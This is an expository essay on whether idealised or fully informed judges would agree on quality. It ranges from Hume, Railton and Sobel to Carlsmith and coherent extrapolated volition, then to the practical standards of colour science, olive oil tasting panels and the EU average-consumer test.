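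Sobel's argument gives much less support to comparison. A reader who has known only ballads may hear a ballad perfectly well and love it. After ten years of reading Milton, she may find the same lines painful, as Hume expects, even if she hears nothing in them that she missed before. In that case her taste has changed, but her view of the ballad hasn't become more accurate. The argument doesn't justify impartiality either, because a father could hear every wrong note in his daughter's playing and still love it. An idealiser who wants these traits needs some other reason, such as Hume's wish for a rule that can reconcile people's different feelings. That may be a good reason to want impartial and widely read judges on a prize jury, but it is less clear why the father should want such a judge.

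### Levinson's "real problem"

In *Hume's Standard of Taste: The Real Problem* (2002), Jerrold Levinson asks why an ordinary person should care what ideal critics prefer. A man who loves film scores can accept that ideal critics exist, that we know who they are, and that they prefer late Beethoven quartets to film scores, and still ask why this should matter to him. He isn't mistaken about his own enjoyment. A solution to the circularity problem would show whose taste is more delicate, but not why he should want to share it.

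Levinson starts with masterworks, which have shown an unusual capacity to reward attention by pleasing people across centuries and cultures. Ideal critics can appreciate these works fully, and they know lesser works too. Their preference for one piece over another is therefore evidence that the preferred piece can give a more worthwhile experience, one that an ordinary listener could have if he learned how to listen. John Stuart Mill used a similar test when he ranked one pleasure above another by the preferences of people who knew both. *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume's Standard of Taste* builds on Levinson and treats the standard as a way to predict which works will please us most.

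If the critics' verdict is a prediction, the man who follows it risks wasting his time, because he may not be enough like the critics to end up enjoying what they enjoy. Copying them may also be a mistake. Jurjako borrows an example from Michael Smith about a man who loses so badly at squash that he wants to hit his opponent with the racket. A perfectly rational version of him would walk over and shake hands. But the furious man might lose control if he tried this, so his rational counterpart would *advise* him to leave the court. Similarly, a critic who loves the quartets might advise a beginner to start with something else.

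Levinson later worried that personal taste would disappear if everyone pursued the critics' ideal. *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal* argues that his solutions fail and that the problem may not be real.

### Wine without the price tag

If deferring to experts is risky, we can ask how often it succeeds. *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) analysed 6,175 ratings from 17 blind tastings in the United States. The 506 volunteers tasted 523 wines costing $1.65 to $150 a bottle. Neither the tasters nor the people pouring knew anything about a wine except its colour. Tasters rated each wine "Bad", "Okay", "Good" or "Great", scored from 1 to 4, before any discussion. About 12% had some training, such as a sommelier course.

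Novices liked expensive wines slightly less. When one wine cost ten times as much as another, the model predicted that novices would rate it about 0.11 lower on the four-point scale, which Goldstein and colleagues convert to 4 points out of 100. It predicted that trained tasters would rate it about 7 points out of 100 higher. The difference between the two groups is statistically significant (p = 0.015), but the trained tasters' preference for expensive wine is significant only at the 10% level (p = 0.095). Price and training together explained about 0.5% of the variation in ratings, so a novice who chose by price would hardly notice the effect.

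Price is only a rough stand-in for expert opinion, and a sommelier course doesn't make someone one of Hume's critics. The economist Roman Weil came closer to testing a critic's verdicts in an experiment that Goldstein and colleagues describe. He used pairs of wines that differed only in vintage, where the critic Robert Parker had praised one year and rated the other from average to appalling. Tasters received three glasses, two of them from the same bottle, and tried to pick the odd one out. They succeeded 41% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Those who succeeded were about as likely to prefer the bad vintage as the good one. This even split is weaker evidence than it looks, because if everyone who couldn't taste the difference guessed, only about 12% of the tasters could really taste it, and most of the correct answers were lucky. The low success rate matters more,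 because a person who can't distinguish two wines won't enjoy the taste of the one Parker prefers any more than the other.

None of this refutes Levinson, who claims that people benefit from training their taste, not that novices benefit from buying what experts prefer. To test his claim, researchers would have to follow the same people before and after training. Goldstein and colleagues can't tell whether the trained tasters acquired their preferences through training or took up wine because they already had them.

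Their figures do suggest that someone who mostly drinks cheap wine might enjoy it less after a sommelier course. For a $100 bottle, the model predicts a rating of 2.30 from trained tasters and 2.12 from novices, but for a $10 bottle it predicts 2.10 from trained tasters and 2.23 from novices. The ratings cross at about $26, and most of the wines in the study cost between $6 and $15. Hume conceded that a very delicate palate can greatly inconvenience a man and his friends, though he thought that delicate taste in beauty was always desirable. But he also wrote that greatly inferior work pains people who know the best, so a well-read person may likewise enjoy most poems less.

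## Would fully informed judges reach one verdict?

If a sommelier course can make cheap wine less enjoyable, we might ask what a drinker would like if she knew everything about wine and about herself. Several philosophers have defined a person's good roughly as what she would like if she were fully informed. Their theories concern what is good *for* someone, such as a drink, a career or a whole life, rather than what makes a poem good. But the informed-responder standard is worked out in more detail there than in theories of taste, and critics have closely examined whether full information leads to a single verdict.

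### Brandt's therapy

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed to replace talk of what is good with talk of what people rationally desire. He tested desires with an imaginary procedure called "cognitive psychotherapy". As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, the person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moment. A desire is irrational if it would fade under this treatment, and rational otherwise. Brandt wanted only facts and logic to affect the desires, so he ruled out the influence of somebody's prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced feelings such as relaxation.

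These exclusions sort the five readings of the goldfish poem rather well. They rule out the famous name because it works through prestige, the compliment because it is evaluative language, and the drinks because they induce relaxation. They permit the note on metre because it is plain information. We can also apply the exclusions without first knowing whether the poem is good, which we could not do with Wright's "morally suitable" judge.

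But the procedure shows only whether a desire would change, not whether it ought to. Sennett describes an alcoholic who has lost his job, his family and his friends, knows exactly why, and still craves drink. Knowing the facts doesn't remove his craving, so it is rational by Brandt's definition. Brandt accepted that some desires learned early in life would resist any treatment and so count as rational. Sennett suggests calling desires that facts cannot change "non-rational" instead.

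Facts can also destroy a harmless desire. A diner who repeatedly and vividly pictured what his stomach does to soup might stop wanting soup, though nothing is wrong with it. Allan Gibbard raised a similar objection about vivid knowledge of people's innards. Brandt tried to limit such cases by condemning a desire only to the extent that repeatedly picturing the facts would *actually* weaken it. Adrian Piper replies in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that this restriction doesn't limit them, because what would "actually" happen in a therapy nobody undergoes is still hypothetical.

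### Railton's adviser

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination and knows everything about Lonnie's body, mind and circumstances. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for Lonnie.

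Railton treats the improved self as an adviser, like the squash player's rational counterpart, instead of an example to copy. It says what it would want the actual person to want if it were in her position. What it wants for itself is a poor guide, because its needs may differ from hers. For example, it has no wish to learn, since it already knows everything. If a person's good were whatever her improved self wanted for itself, education would not be good for the ignorant. Likewise, a fully informed reader of the goldfish poem has no use for a note on its metre, though the actual reader may need one. Railton's approach avoids the mistake of overlooking such differences, which philosophers call the conditional fallacy. It resembles the problem with the shy chameleon, where creating the right conditions changed the animal's colour.

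Even the adviser can go wrong. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), a blog post, describes a man whose strongest desire is to die if he ever becomes stupider than he was. His improved self shares this desire, so it would want to be dead if it returned to the man's ordinary mind. It sees that return as a catastrophic decline, although the man himself hasn't declined at all.

The post credits the philosopher Liz Harman with two repairs. We can hold the meaning of the desire constant, so that "stupider" always means stupider than the actual man. Or we can ask the improved self to suppose that it is, and always has been, the actual man. It might then advise him to take a logic course, even though its own logic is perfect. Both repairs work in principle, but Railton warns that an improved self may be psychologically unable to set its own desires aside. He compares this to how asking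 people about their preferences can change the preferences they express.

Railton also has an unusual answer to the *Euthyphro* question. He holds that facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and surroundings make the fluids good for him, and that these facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would recommend them. Similarly, a perfectly informed physicist would give a radioactive decay a one-in-five chance because that is its chance. Lonnie-Plus therefore detects what is good for Lonnie, which gives Railton a reply to Enoch's question about why anyone should improve the judge. But the relevant facts include what Lonnie likes and could come to like, and they may not be definite enough to support one recommendation.

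### Can one mind compare two lives?

Someone who has never tried pineapple, to use an example of Sobel's, can find out whether she loves it with one bite. She can't sample a life as a nun and a life as a jazz singer so easily. In 1994, fifteen years before he defended idealisation against Enoch, Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that full-information theories are unworkable for this reason. His argument runs roughly as follows:

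1. On these theories, what is good for a person is what she would prefer if she were fully informed about the lives open to her.
2. To be fully informed about a life, she must know what living it is like, and she can learn some of this only by living it.
3. If she lives the lives one after another and remembers them, the earlier ones change what the later ones are like.
4. If she forgets each life before starting the next, her judgements at different times may conflict, and nothing settles which of them counts.
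5. So there is no single preference that she would have if she were fully informed.

Premise 3 also applies to taste. A reader who remembers ten years of reading Milton can't discover what it is like to know only ballads. Restoring all her memories at the end would not obviously help with premise 4, because she would have to weigh thousands of lives at once. Sobel suggests that she might go mad, or find her old self so pitiful that she wished it dead.

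Connie Rosati's 1995 article *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* reaches a similar conclusion by asking what sort of person the adviser would have to be. In a review, Norlin (1995) describes her example of a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. We can set out the argument like this:

1. The adviser must fully appreciate both lives.
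2. To appreciate a life fully, one must have the sensibilities of the person who lives it.
3. The two lives require incompatible sensibilities.
4. To prefer one life to the other, the adviser needs a settled personality of its own.
5. A mind that could take on both sets of sensibilities would be too changeable to have such a personality.

If all five premises are true, no adviser can do the job. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, but not that one is impossible. Premise 2 is the weakest. Anton Tupa argues in a 2006 thesis that an adviser can assess a life from facts about it, without taking the point of view of the person living it. A good biographer seems to do something like this. But for a quality such as "delicious", the reaction itself matters, and a taster who knew every fact about durian but couldn't enjoy it would lack the reaction the theory needs.

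Rosati adds that even a coherent adviser might have no authority over the person she advises. A tactless woman may need an adviser who can feel her friends' embarrassment, but if she lacks that sympathy herself, she may not care what the adviser wants. Similarly, a person who hates chocolate needn't order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants her to. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies that a person's motives include her ideals, so a tactless woman who wishes she were kinder already has a reason to listen to the adviser. This reply doesn't apply to someone who is content to be tactless.

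Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, raises a related objection with the example of David, who is miserable abroad and doesn't know about a music festival near his flat. If we must know that music is good for David before we can say what ideal David would recommend, the theory is circular. If the recommendation comes from David's present tastes, his good depends on his own psychology. If it comes from tastes that only ideal David has, it gives the actual David no reason to go. Railton can accept the dependence on psychology, since he says openly that value is relational. He can also deny the circularity, because David has his dispositions whether or not anyone knows about them. The charge that David has no reason to go is harder to answer if he would have to change a great deal before he enjoyed the music.

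### The same facts, told differently

David Velleman found a problem that arises even when the judge isn't comparing whole lives. In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), he pointed out that a person's response to a fact depends on how she represents it. She can represent a death toll as a number, a photograph or a story about one family. All three may be accurate and vivid yet produce different desires, and the facts don't determine which she should use. Brandt asked for "ideally vivid" representation, but choosing the ideal one seems to need the kind of value judgement he wanted to keep out.

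Even a judge who sees every representation has to see them in some order. Someone who first hears a song in a cover version may always find the original slightly wrong, and she can't go back and hear the original first. If order matters, two versions of the same judge could end up with the same information but different tastes.

Railton saw this problem and answered it cautiously. People often know how a small change in belief would affect a desire. For example, if Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving. A large change is a series of small ones, so we might be able to extend these predictions all the way to Lonnie-Plus. This works only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the result, which Railton calls a big "if". He also observes that people's desires tend to become more alike as their beliefs do. That is some evidence for convergence,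 but people who share beliefs often share an upbringing too.

New information might even produce a desire by accident. The 2007 blog post describes an imaginary case in which learning every fact about snails gives people a deep wish to count blades of grass. A commenter replies that a fully informed person would also know how oddly the wish arose, and might form a stronger desire to resist it. That reply would help with the snail case but less with the cover version, since a listener can know why she prefers it and still prefer it.

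### Stopping short of full information

A theory can avoid many of these objections by requiring its judge to know less. Norlin notes that Rosati attacks only theories whose judge knows *everything* about her options. Rosati might accept a theory in which "fully informed" meant knowing all that a person is capable of knowing. She speaks favourably of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Lonnie, for example, needs only one fact about dehydration to choose a drink.

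This partial idealisation gives a believable verdict in Lonnie's case because further facts are unlikely to reverse it. In other cases the verdict may keep changing. The goldfish poem may seem better when the reader learns about its metre, then worse when she learns that the chatbot has written forty others with the same rhythm. A theorist who stops after the first fact needs a reason other than that the reader now likes the poem.

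Others keep the fully informed judge but let it make mistakes. In *Against utilitarianism*, a discussion of Sobel's argument, Gwern says that Sobel requires a judge who never errs, and that no moral system could meet this demand. A commenter there compares Alice and Bob, who each live for only one day. Alice spends hers reading a good book and Bob spends his being beaten up by baboons, and anyone can tell which day is better. In a 2006 thesis, Stephen Campbell defends rough comparisons between pairs of lives, counting close cases as roughly equal.

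These replies show that people can often compare lives, but they don't fully defend the definition. If the judge's verdict *makes* one life better, the judge can't be wrong, just as Enoch's watch couldn't be slow if its reading fixed the time. The replies work better for someone who uses an imagined judge to estimate a value that has some other basis.

### Carlsmith's galaxy-sized adviser

Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) challenges the view that something is valuable for a person because an idealised version of her would value it. Carlsmith had been inclined to accept this view. He notes that a fully informed human would hardly be human, and he imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's favourite world consists of light bouncing between tiny mirrors in patterns that the actual Joe can't understand. The actual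 Joe would rather create a world of happy puppies, which galaxy Joe considers a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may see something precious that Joe is missing, or his tastes may have become alien.

This is the problem of *indeterminacy*. Different ways of improving a person lead to different values, and it isn't clear which is right. Carlsmith's more ordinary example is a novel that contains no falsehoods but reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist would call the novel brainwashing before reading it and enlightening afterwards. We might distrust any influence that would have worked whatever its message, such as an orator who can persuade people of anything, but that test would also count against people's love of their home towns, since they would have loved a different town if they had grown up there.

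Asking the person which improvements to trust leads to circularity. If we use her present opinion, we give her views about method an authority that we deny to her other, equally unimproved views. We could use her idealised opinion instead, but then we must already know how to idealise her.

Carlsmith's remaining worry is passivity. A person who expects an improved self to reveal her values may keep waiting for instructions when she has to make a choice. A reader deciding whether to spend ten years on Milton is partly deciding what kind of reader to become. Her future selves can tell her how each choice would feel, but she still has to decide which of them to listen to.

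In the essay's comment thread, one reader proposed moving in small steps instead of jumping to galaxy Joe. A person makes a modest improvement that she already trusts, and the improved version chooses the next one. Carlsmith agreed that this was a reasonable process to defer to. It would protect the altruist from the novel, as long as she and her successors declined to read it. But a series of approved steps can still end somewhere the original person would hate. The restaurant chain that slowly reshapes a town's tastes might pass this test if each year's diners approved of the next year's slightly sweeter sauce. The commenter also called idealisation a useful guide to what is good but a poor definition of it, and expected simple versions to become less useful after the most obvious improvements.

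### Building the judge

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a very powerful AI should act on an idealised judgement of this kind, which he called humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Without a list of values from its programmers, the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wished to be. It would then act where these extrapolated wishes agreed, and hold back where they conflicted or where the prediction was too uncertain.

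Sobel's argument is less of a problem for CEV than for Railton's theory, because CEV can be used to estimate what people value without defining value, and an estimate can tolerate some error. Yudkowsky also planned from the start for the AI to consider a range of possible extrapolations. In later versions, conflicting views are represented by delegates in an imaginary parliament, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

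Majority voting can produce circular preferences. Suppose three delegates rank three futures ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* notes that a 2021 version with separate votes on separate decisions would sometimes have preferences like these. Another version avoids this by holding a single vote on which successor AI to build.

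Velleman's and Carlsmith's objections apply more strongly to CEV, because the programmers would have to choose how the AI presents facts to the people it simulates, and in what order. The phrase "grown up further together" already favours one sort of development over others. Rosati's worry also applies, since actual people may not care what their extrapolated versions want. Treating CEV as an estimate helps only if there is something definite to estimate.

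### No fact, or one fact for each judge

If ideal judges disagree, it doesn't immediately follow that there is no fact about quality. That depends on which of two definitions we started with:

> x is good if and only if every ideal judge would favour it.

> x is good for A if and only if A's own ideal judge would favour it.

The first definition resembles Firth's definition of rightness. If some ideal judges love the goldfish poem and others are bored by it, the poem isn't good. It isn't bad either if being bad requires every ideal judge to dislike it, and there may be no further fact about how good it is. Under the second definition, the same disagreement shows only that the poem is good for some readers and not for others, as coriander is delicious only for some people. Railton accepts this kind of result and doubts that one sort of life would suit everyone.

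Norlin warns against confusing the choice between a relative and a universal standard with the choice of how much information to require. Someone could hold that all well-informed judges would agree without requiring them to be fully informed, or that what is good would differ from one fully informed judge to another. Giving judges more information may reduce their disagreement without making a relative standard universal.

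Making quality relative to a person doesn't help when her own ideal versions disagree. Suppose a reader would love the poem if she learned about its metre before reading the chatbot's forty other poems, but would be bored by it if she read those poems first. She is not yet either of these future readers, so neither has a better claim to speak for her, and there may be no fact about whether the poem is good for her. This differs from the ties Railton allows for, in which a person's ideal self finds two lives equally appealing and she can safely choose either.

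Such gaps needn't affect every judgement. A commenter on Gwern's post compares them to baldness, where a good definition classifies the clear cases but leaves others undecided. Every informed version of the reader might prefer the goldfish poem to a page of misprints, and none would choose Bob's day with the baboons. In less clear cases, though, a chatbot could change her verdict by choosing which true thing to tell her first, and neither verdict would be wrong.

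## How do colour science and taste panels standardise human judges?

Paint makers and food inspectors need quick, repeatable answers, so they can't wait for fully informed judges to agree. Instead, they choose real people, set the conditions under which those people look or taste, and adopt the result as a standard. Colour scientists have done this since 1931 and the olive oil trade since 1987. Both fix the responders (S) and the conditions (C) by convention, as courts do more loosely when they appeal to a "reasonable person".

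### Seventeen people and a split circle

In 1931 the International Commission on Illumination (CIE, after its French name) published a "standard observer", a set of numbers that represents the colour vision of a normal person. The numbers came from two British experiments in the 1920s. The physicist W. David Wright tested ten people, and John Guild tested seven.

Each observer looked at a small circle split down the middle. One half showed light of a single wavelength, and the other showed a mixture of red, green and blue light. The observer adjusted the brightness of each of the three colours until the two halves looked the same. For some wavelengths, such as those between blue and green, no mixture worked. The experimenters then added red light to the single-wavelength half until the two halves matched, and recorded this as a negative amount of red.

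Wright and Guild had used different red, green and blue lights. The CIE converted both sets of results to one common set of lights and averaged them. It then transformed the averages to remove the negative numbers, because people did these calculations by hand. The result is three curves, x̄, ȳ and z̄, which give the standard observer's response to each wavelength λ. For a light with power S(λ) at each wavelength, the first of three colour values is:

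> X = ∫ S(λ) x̄(λ) dλ

The other two values, Y and Z, are calculated in the same way from ȳ and z̄. Two lights match for the standard observer if and only if all three values are equal, even if the lights are physically very different. A pure yellow light, for example, can match a mixture of green and red.

The observers only had to say whether they could see a difference between the two halves, not what colour either was. This avoids much of the trouble with defining "red". It also means that a car maker can use the standard observer to check whether the door matches the bonnet, but not whether either looks red.

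The circle filled only 2° of the observer's view, about the size of a 1.7 cm disc held 50 cm away, because scientists believed that the colour-sensitive cells lay within that central area of the retina. But people usually look at larger things, such as walls and coats. Two colours that match in a small patch may not match in a large one, because a yellow pigment covers the centre of the retina and absorbs some blue light. In 1964 the CIE added a second observer for a 10° view, based on newer experiments with several dozen people, and kept the first for small patches. Two fabrics can match for one official observer and not for the other, so a manufacturer has to specify which observer it means.

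### Choosing and training an olive oil taster

A producer may call an oil "extra virgin" only if it passes both chemical tests and a tasting. The International Olive Council's *Trade Standard Applying to Olive Oils and Olive Pomace Oils* (2026) lists the limits agreed by member governments, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/2104* (2022) sets the European Union's own legal limits to reflect them. An extra virgin oil's acidity, for example, must not exceed 0.8 grams per 100 grams. A panel of 8 to 12 people does the tasting, under rules in the International Olive Council's *Method for the organoleptic assessment of virgin olive oil* (2024) ("organoleptic" means by smell, taste and touch).

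According to the International Olive Council's *Guide for the selection, training and quality control* (2024), "any normal person" can in theory become a taster, but the panel leader turns away people who lack interest or free time, or who can't describe what they taste. Some people can't smell particular odours, and a candidate who misses faint rancidity is unsuitable.

The main test uses twelve glasses of the same smell at different strengths. For most smells, the strength falls by a factor of 1.5 from each glass to the next. The candidate smells the whole row and leaves the room. The leader takes out one glass, closes the gap and puts the glass at the end. The candidate then returns and tries to put it back in its place by smell. Each candidate does this with four glasses for each of four attributes, usually three defects and bitterness. The leader squares the number of places each glass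 is out and adds up the squares, so putting the tenth glass in seventh place adds nine points. A candidate fails if the total is above 34 or if any glass is more than three places out.

Like the key in Hume's cask, this test checks people's palates against a physical fact. The leader mixed the glasses, so their correct order doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Candidates who pass then train for about 40 hours, partly by comparing their scores with those already assigned to sample oils.

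Tasters sit in separate booths and work in silence. They must not wear perfume, eat in the hour before the tasting, or smoke or drink coffee in the half hour before it. They taste between ten and noon, when people are hungry enough to smell well but not so hungry that it distracts them. The oil is at 28 °C, in a covered glass with a random code. A draft in the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) explains that the glass is dark so that the oil's colour can't prejudice the taster. Tasters should assess at most four oils in a session, and they chew a slice of apple between oils.

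These precautions resemble those of Sobel's ice cream tester, and they remove perturbing factors that the trade already knows about. A closed list of such factors could not define normal conditions, but the International Olive Council can revise its list. It did so in 2026, when *Revising the method for the organoleptic assessment of virgin olive oil* replaced the guide to tasting rooms. The draft of that decision had raised the maximum room temperature from 25 °C to 28 °C.

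### Nine tasters grade an oil

Each taster marks the strength of every defect and every positive attribute on a 10 cm line. The panel leader finds the median (the middle score) for each attribute, and the grade depends on the median for fruitiness and the median for the strongest defect:

| Grade | Strongest defect | Fruitiness |
|---|---|---|
| Extra virgin | 0.0 | above 0.0 |
| Virgin | above 0.0, up to 3.5 | above 0.0 |
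| Ordinary virgin | above 3.5, up to 6.0 | any |
| Ordinary virgin (alternative) | up to 3.5 | 0.0 |
| Lampante (needs refining before anyone eats it) | above 6.0 | any |

Suppose nine tasters assess an oil that has passed the chemical tests, and give these scores:

| Attribute | Scores, lowest to highest | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Fruitiness | 3.4, 3.8, 4.0, 4.1, 4.3, 4.5, 4.8, 5.0, 5.6 | 4.3 |
| Rancidity | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1.2, 1.5, 1.8, 2.1 | 0.0 |

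The leader next checks whether the tasters agree closely enough. The measure uses the interquartile range (IQR), which is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. With nine tasters these are the third and seventh scores, so the IQR for fruitiness is 4.8 − 4.0 = 0.8. For N tasters:

> s* = (1.25 × IQR) / (1.35 × √N) = (1.25 × 0.8) / (1.35 × 3) ≈ 0.25

> coefficient of variation = 100 × s* / median ≈ 5.7%

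The limit is 20%, so the result stands and the oil is extra virgin, although four of the nine tasters found it rancid. The coefficient can't be calculated for rancidity because the median is zero, so this split doesn't trigger a second tasting.

If one of the five who tasted nothing wrong had instead given rancidity a score of 0.8, the median would have risen to 0.8 and the coefficient to about 58%, and the leader would have had to repeat the tasting. If the second session then produced rancidity scores of 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7, 1.9 and 2.3, the median would be 1.4 and the coefficient 11%. That one taster's score would have led to a retest that lowered the oil from the top grade to virgin, provided it still tasted fruity.

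The formula divides by √N, so the limit applies to how precisely the panel has estimated the median rather than to how much individual tasters differ. A panel of twelve can therefore pass with a wider spread of scores than a panel of eight.

The median also protects a verdict from one eccentric taster, but it can hide real observations. Suppose our nine tasters split as Hume's kinsmen did, with four finding only rancidity and four others only mustiness. The median for each defect is zero, so the oil counts as extra virgin even though eight of the nine noticed a defect. A panel leader might question this result, since the Council tells leaders to ask tasters to revise anomalous sheets. That could correct a mistake, but it could also encourage tasters to agree with the leader.

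### How consistent are the judges?

The best-known test of expert tasters is Hodgson's *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (2008), which covered between 65 and 70 judges a year from 2005 to 2008. The judges worked in panels of four, and each panel received 30 wines, three of them poured from the same bottle. Only about 10% of the judges scored all three within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine anything from a bronze to a gold.

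Experience doesn't seem to make judges consistent. *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges* describes a test that judges pass by scoring identical wines similarly, and that accounts for the chance of passing by luck. Few judges at a major competition passed, and many of those who failed had worked in the wine industry for years. Passing the test would not be enough to show good judgement, because a judge who gave every wine a bronze would be perfectly consistent.

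We can't assume that olive oil tasters are equally erratic. Hodgson's judges tasted thirty wines in one flight, whereas oil tasters stop after four samples. His judges were also deciding how good each wine was, while the Council tells oil tasters to set aside their personal tastes and report only what they perceive. Hodgson found that judges were more consistent about wines they disliked, so oil tasters may be more consistent too, because their system grades oil largely by its faults.

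Still, producers complained early on that different panels gave different verdicts. The International Olive Council replies that the margins of error were no worse than those of many chemical tests, but it decided in 1992 to revise the method. Keeping panels in agreement takes continuous work. According to the Olive Oil World Congress' *IOC reinforces global olive oil standards*, more than 120 panel leaders from 33 countries joined a workshop in September 2025, and each panel assessed over 28 oils so that the organisers could compare results.

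When a panel rejects an oil's declared grade, the producer can ask for two more panels to taste it. The oil keeps its grade only if both confirm it. Suppose, for illustration, that each panel wrongly fails a sound oil one time in ten, wrongly passes a faulty oil equally often, and makes its mistakes independently of the other panels. A sound oil then loses its grade 0.1 × (1 − 0.9²) = 1.9% of the time, while a faulty oil keeps its grade 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1² = 10.9% of the time. So the appeal mainly protects producers. It protects them less if panels tend to make the same mistakes, which is likely when they train on the same samples.

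Chemical tests provide some outside evidence about the panels' verdicts. Olive Oil Times' *Most Imported Extra Virgin Olive Oils Aren’t Extra Virgin* covers an American study in which the standard tests supported only 31% of the panels' negative verdicts, while a different set, used in Germany and Australia, supported 86%. So the tasters were probably detecting something real that the standard tests missed. But both figures cover only oils that the panels had failed. To judge how well the second set of tests agrees with the tasters, we would also need to know how many of the oils that passed the tasting would have failed those tests.

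### Agreement with whom?

The International Olive Council's *Internal quality control guidelines for sensory analysis laboratories* (2026) sets out two checks on each taster. The precision number is the average squared difference between the taster's two scores for the same oil. The deviation number is the average squared difference between the taster's score and the panel's median. Both should be at most 2.0.

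A taster who always scores rancidity exactly two points above the median has a precision number of 0, which is perfect, but a deviation number of 4, so the leader should send her for more training. Her deviation number is the same whether she is exaggerating or has the best sense of smell on the panel.

Laboratories also compare tasters' scores with those of reference oils, which are certified samples or leftovers from earlier comparisons between panels. If they have neither, they prepare their own samples and have at least three accredited panels characterise them. The Council calls closeness to the reference score "trueness", but here it means agreement with other panels. This resembles one side of Lillehammer's dilemma, in which only the reactions themselves support their authority. The glass-ordering test partly answers this worry by showing that tasters can tell a stronger smell from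 a weaker one, but it doesn't show that 3.5 is the right place to divide virgin oil from ordinary virgin.

The Council, not the panel, decided that a rancid flavour makes olive oil worse, when it listed rancidity as a defect and fruitiness as a merit. It has good reasons, because most of the listed defects come from identifiable faults such as fermented olives, dirty equipment or frost. A buyer who cares about careful production can rely on the panel even if she can't taste the difference. But a diner who grew up with slightly rancid oil may like it better, and his enjoyment has no effect on the grade. The panel also excludes people who can't smell faint rancidity, though they may find the cheaper oil just as pleasant.

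Colour science excludes people in a similar way. About one man in twelve of northern European descent has some form of red-green colour blindness. A man with no working green-sensitive cones generally accepts the standard observer's matches, but also accepts many that the standard observer would reject. We might say he lacks an ability, which makes his colour blindness a limiting factor in Pettit's sense. But a goldfish has four kinds of cone where most people have three, and can distinguish some lights that look identical to the standard observer. If the right judge were the one who missed the fewest differences, we would have to prefer the goldfish to the standard observer.

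A better defence of the standard observer is that most people who buy paint and cars have similar eyes. How well this defence works depends on what the standard is for. Someone choosing colours for a railway map needs to know which lines colour-blind passengers will confuse, even if the standard observer can easily tell them apart. A restaurant that wants to know which oil its customers will enjoy would learn more by letting them try two unlabelled oils with bread than by reading the panel's scores.

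## Whose reactions count under the reasonable-person and average-consumer tests?

A court can rarely observe how shoppers reacted to a label they read years ago, so it asks how an imagined person would have reacted. Depending on the country and the subject, that person is the reasonable person, the reasonable consumer or the average consumer, and the court may assume they know a great deal or very little.

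The average consumer's reaction often settles the legal question by definition. Under EU law, even a factually correct statement is misleading if it is likely to deceive the average consumer into a purchase she wouldn't otherwise make. That makes "misleading" a response-dependent quality. But no label would be misleading if the law used an ideal observer as its judge, because nobody can deceive a shopper who knows everything. A better-informed wine taster, by contrast, may find either more or less in a wine.

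### Six-grain eggs

In the late 1980s a German company called Gut Springenheide sold eggs in packs marked "six-grain". Six kinds of cereal made up 60% of the hens' feed, and the company put a slip of paper in each pack praising the feed's effect on the eggs. Food inspectors told the company to remove the description and the slip. An appeal court agreed, because it thought many shoppers would wrongly believe that the hens ate only those six cereals and that the eggs were special. The company complained that the court had no expert evidence of this.

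A higher German court then asked the European Court of Justice whether the answer depended on shoppers' actual expectations, which a survey could measure, or on an "objective" idea of a purchaser that only lawyers could interpret. The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)* (1998) mostly favours the objective test. National courts must go by what the label would lead an average consumer to expect, meaning one who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". A judge who finds a case hard may order a poll or an expert's report for guidance, and national law sets the percentage of misled consumers that would justify a ban.

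Suppose a poll found that 30% of egg buyers thought the hens ate nothing but the six cereals. A judge could ban the label because 30% is a lot of people, or allow it because an observant shopper would know that the slogan doesn't list everything the hens ate. Before 1998, German courts had sometimes banned advertisements that misled only 10 to 15% of the public. The new test made such bans harder, but it didn't set a new percentage.

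The Court chose a fairly careful shopper as its standard because of trade more than psychology. Emiliou (2024), in *Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou delivered on 25 April 2024*, traces the average consumer to cases in which the Court weighed the risk of misleading people against the free movement of goods. A country that could ban any label that confused its least attentive shoppers could keep out many imports. In 1995, for example, the Court considered ice-cream bars imported into Germany from France. Their wrappers said "+10%" in a coloured band that covered more than a tenth of the surface. The Court held that reasonably circumspect consumers know that the size of the band needn't match the size of the increase.

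The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive uses the average consumer as a benchmark. Under its general rule, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts, or is likely to distort, the average consumer's economic behaviour. The Directive states that the average-consumer test "is not a statistical test". Judges must determine the average consumer's typical reaction for themselves, taking account of social, cultural and linguistic factors.

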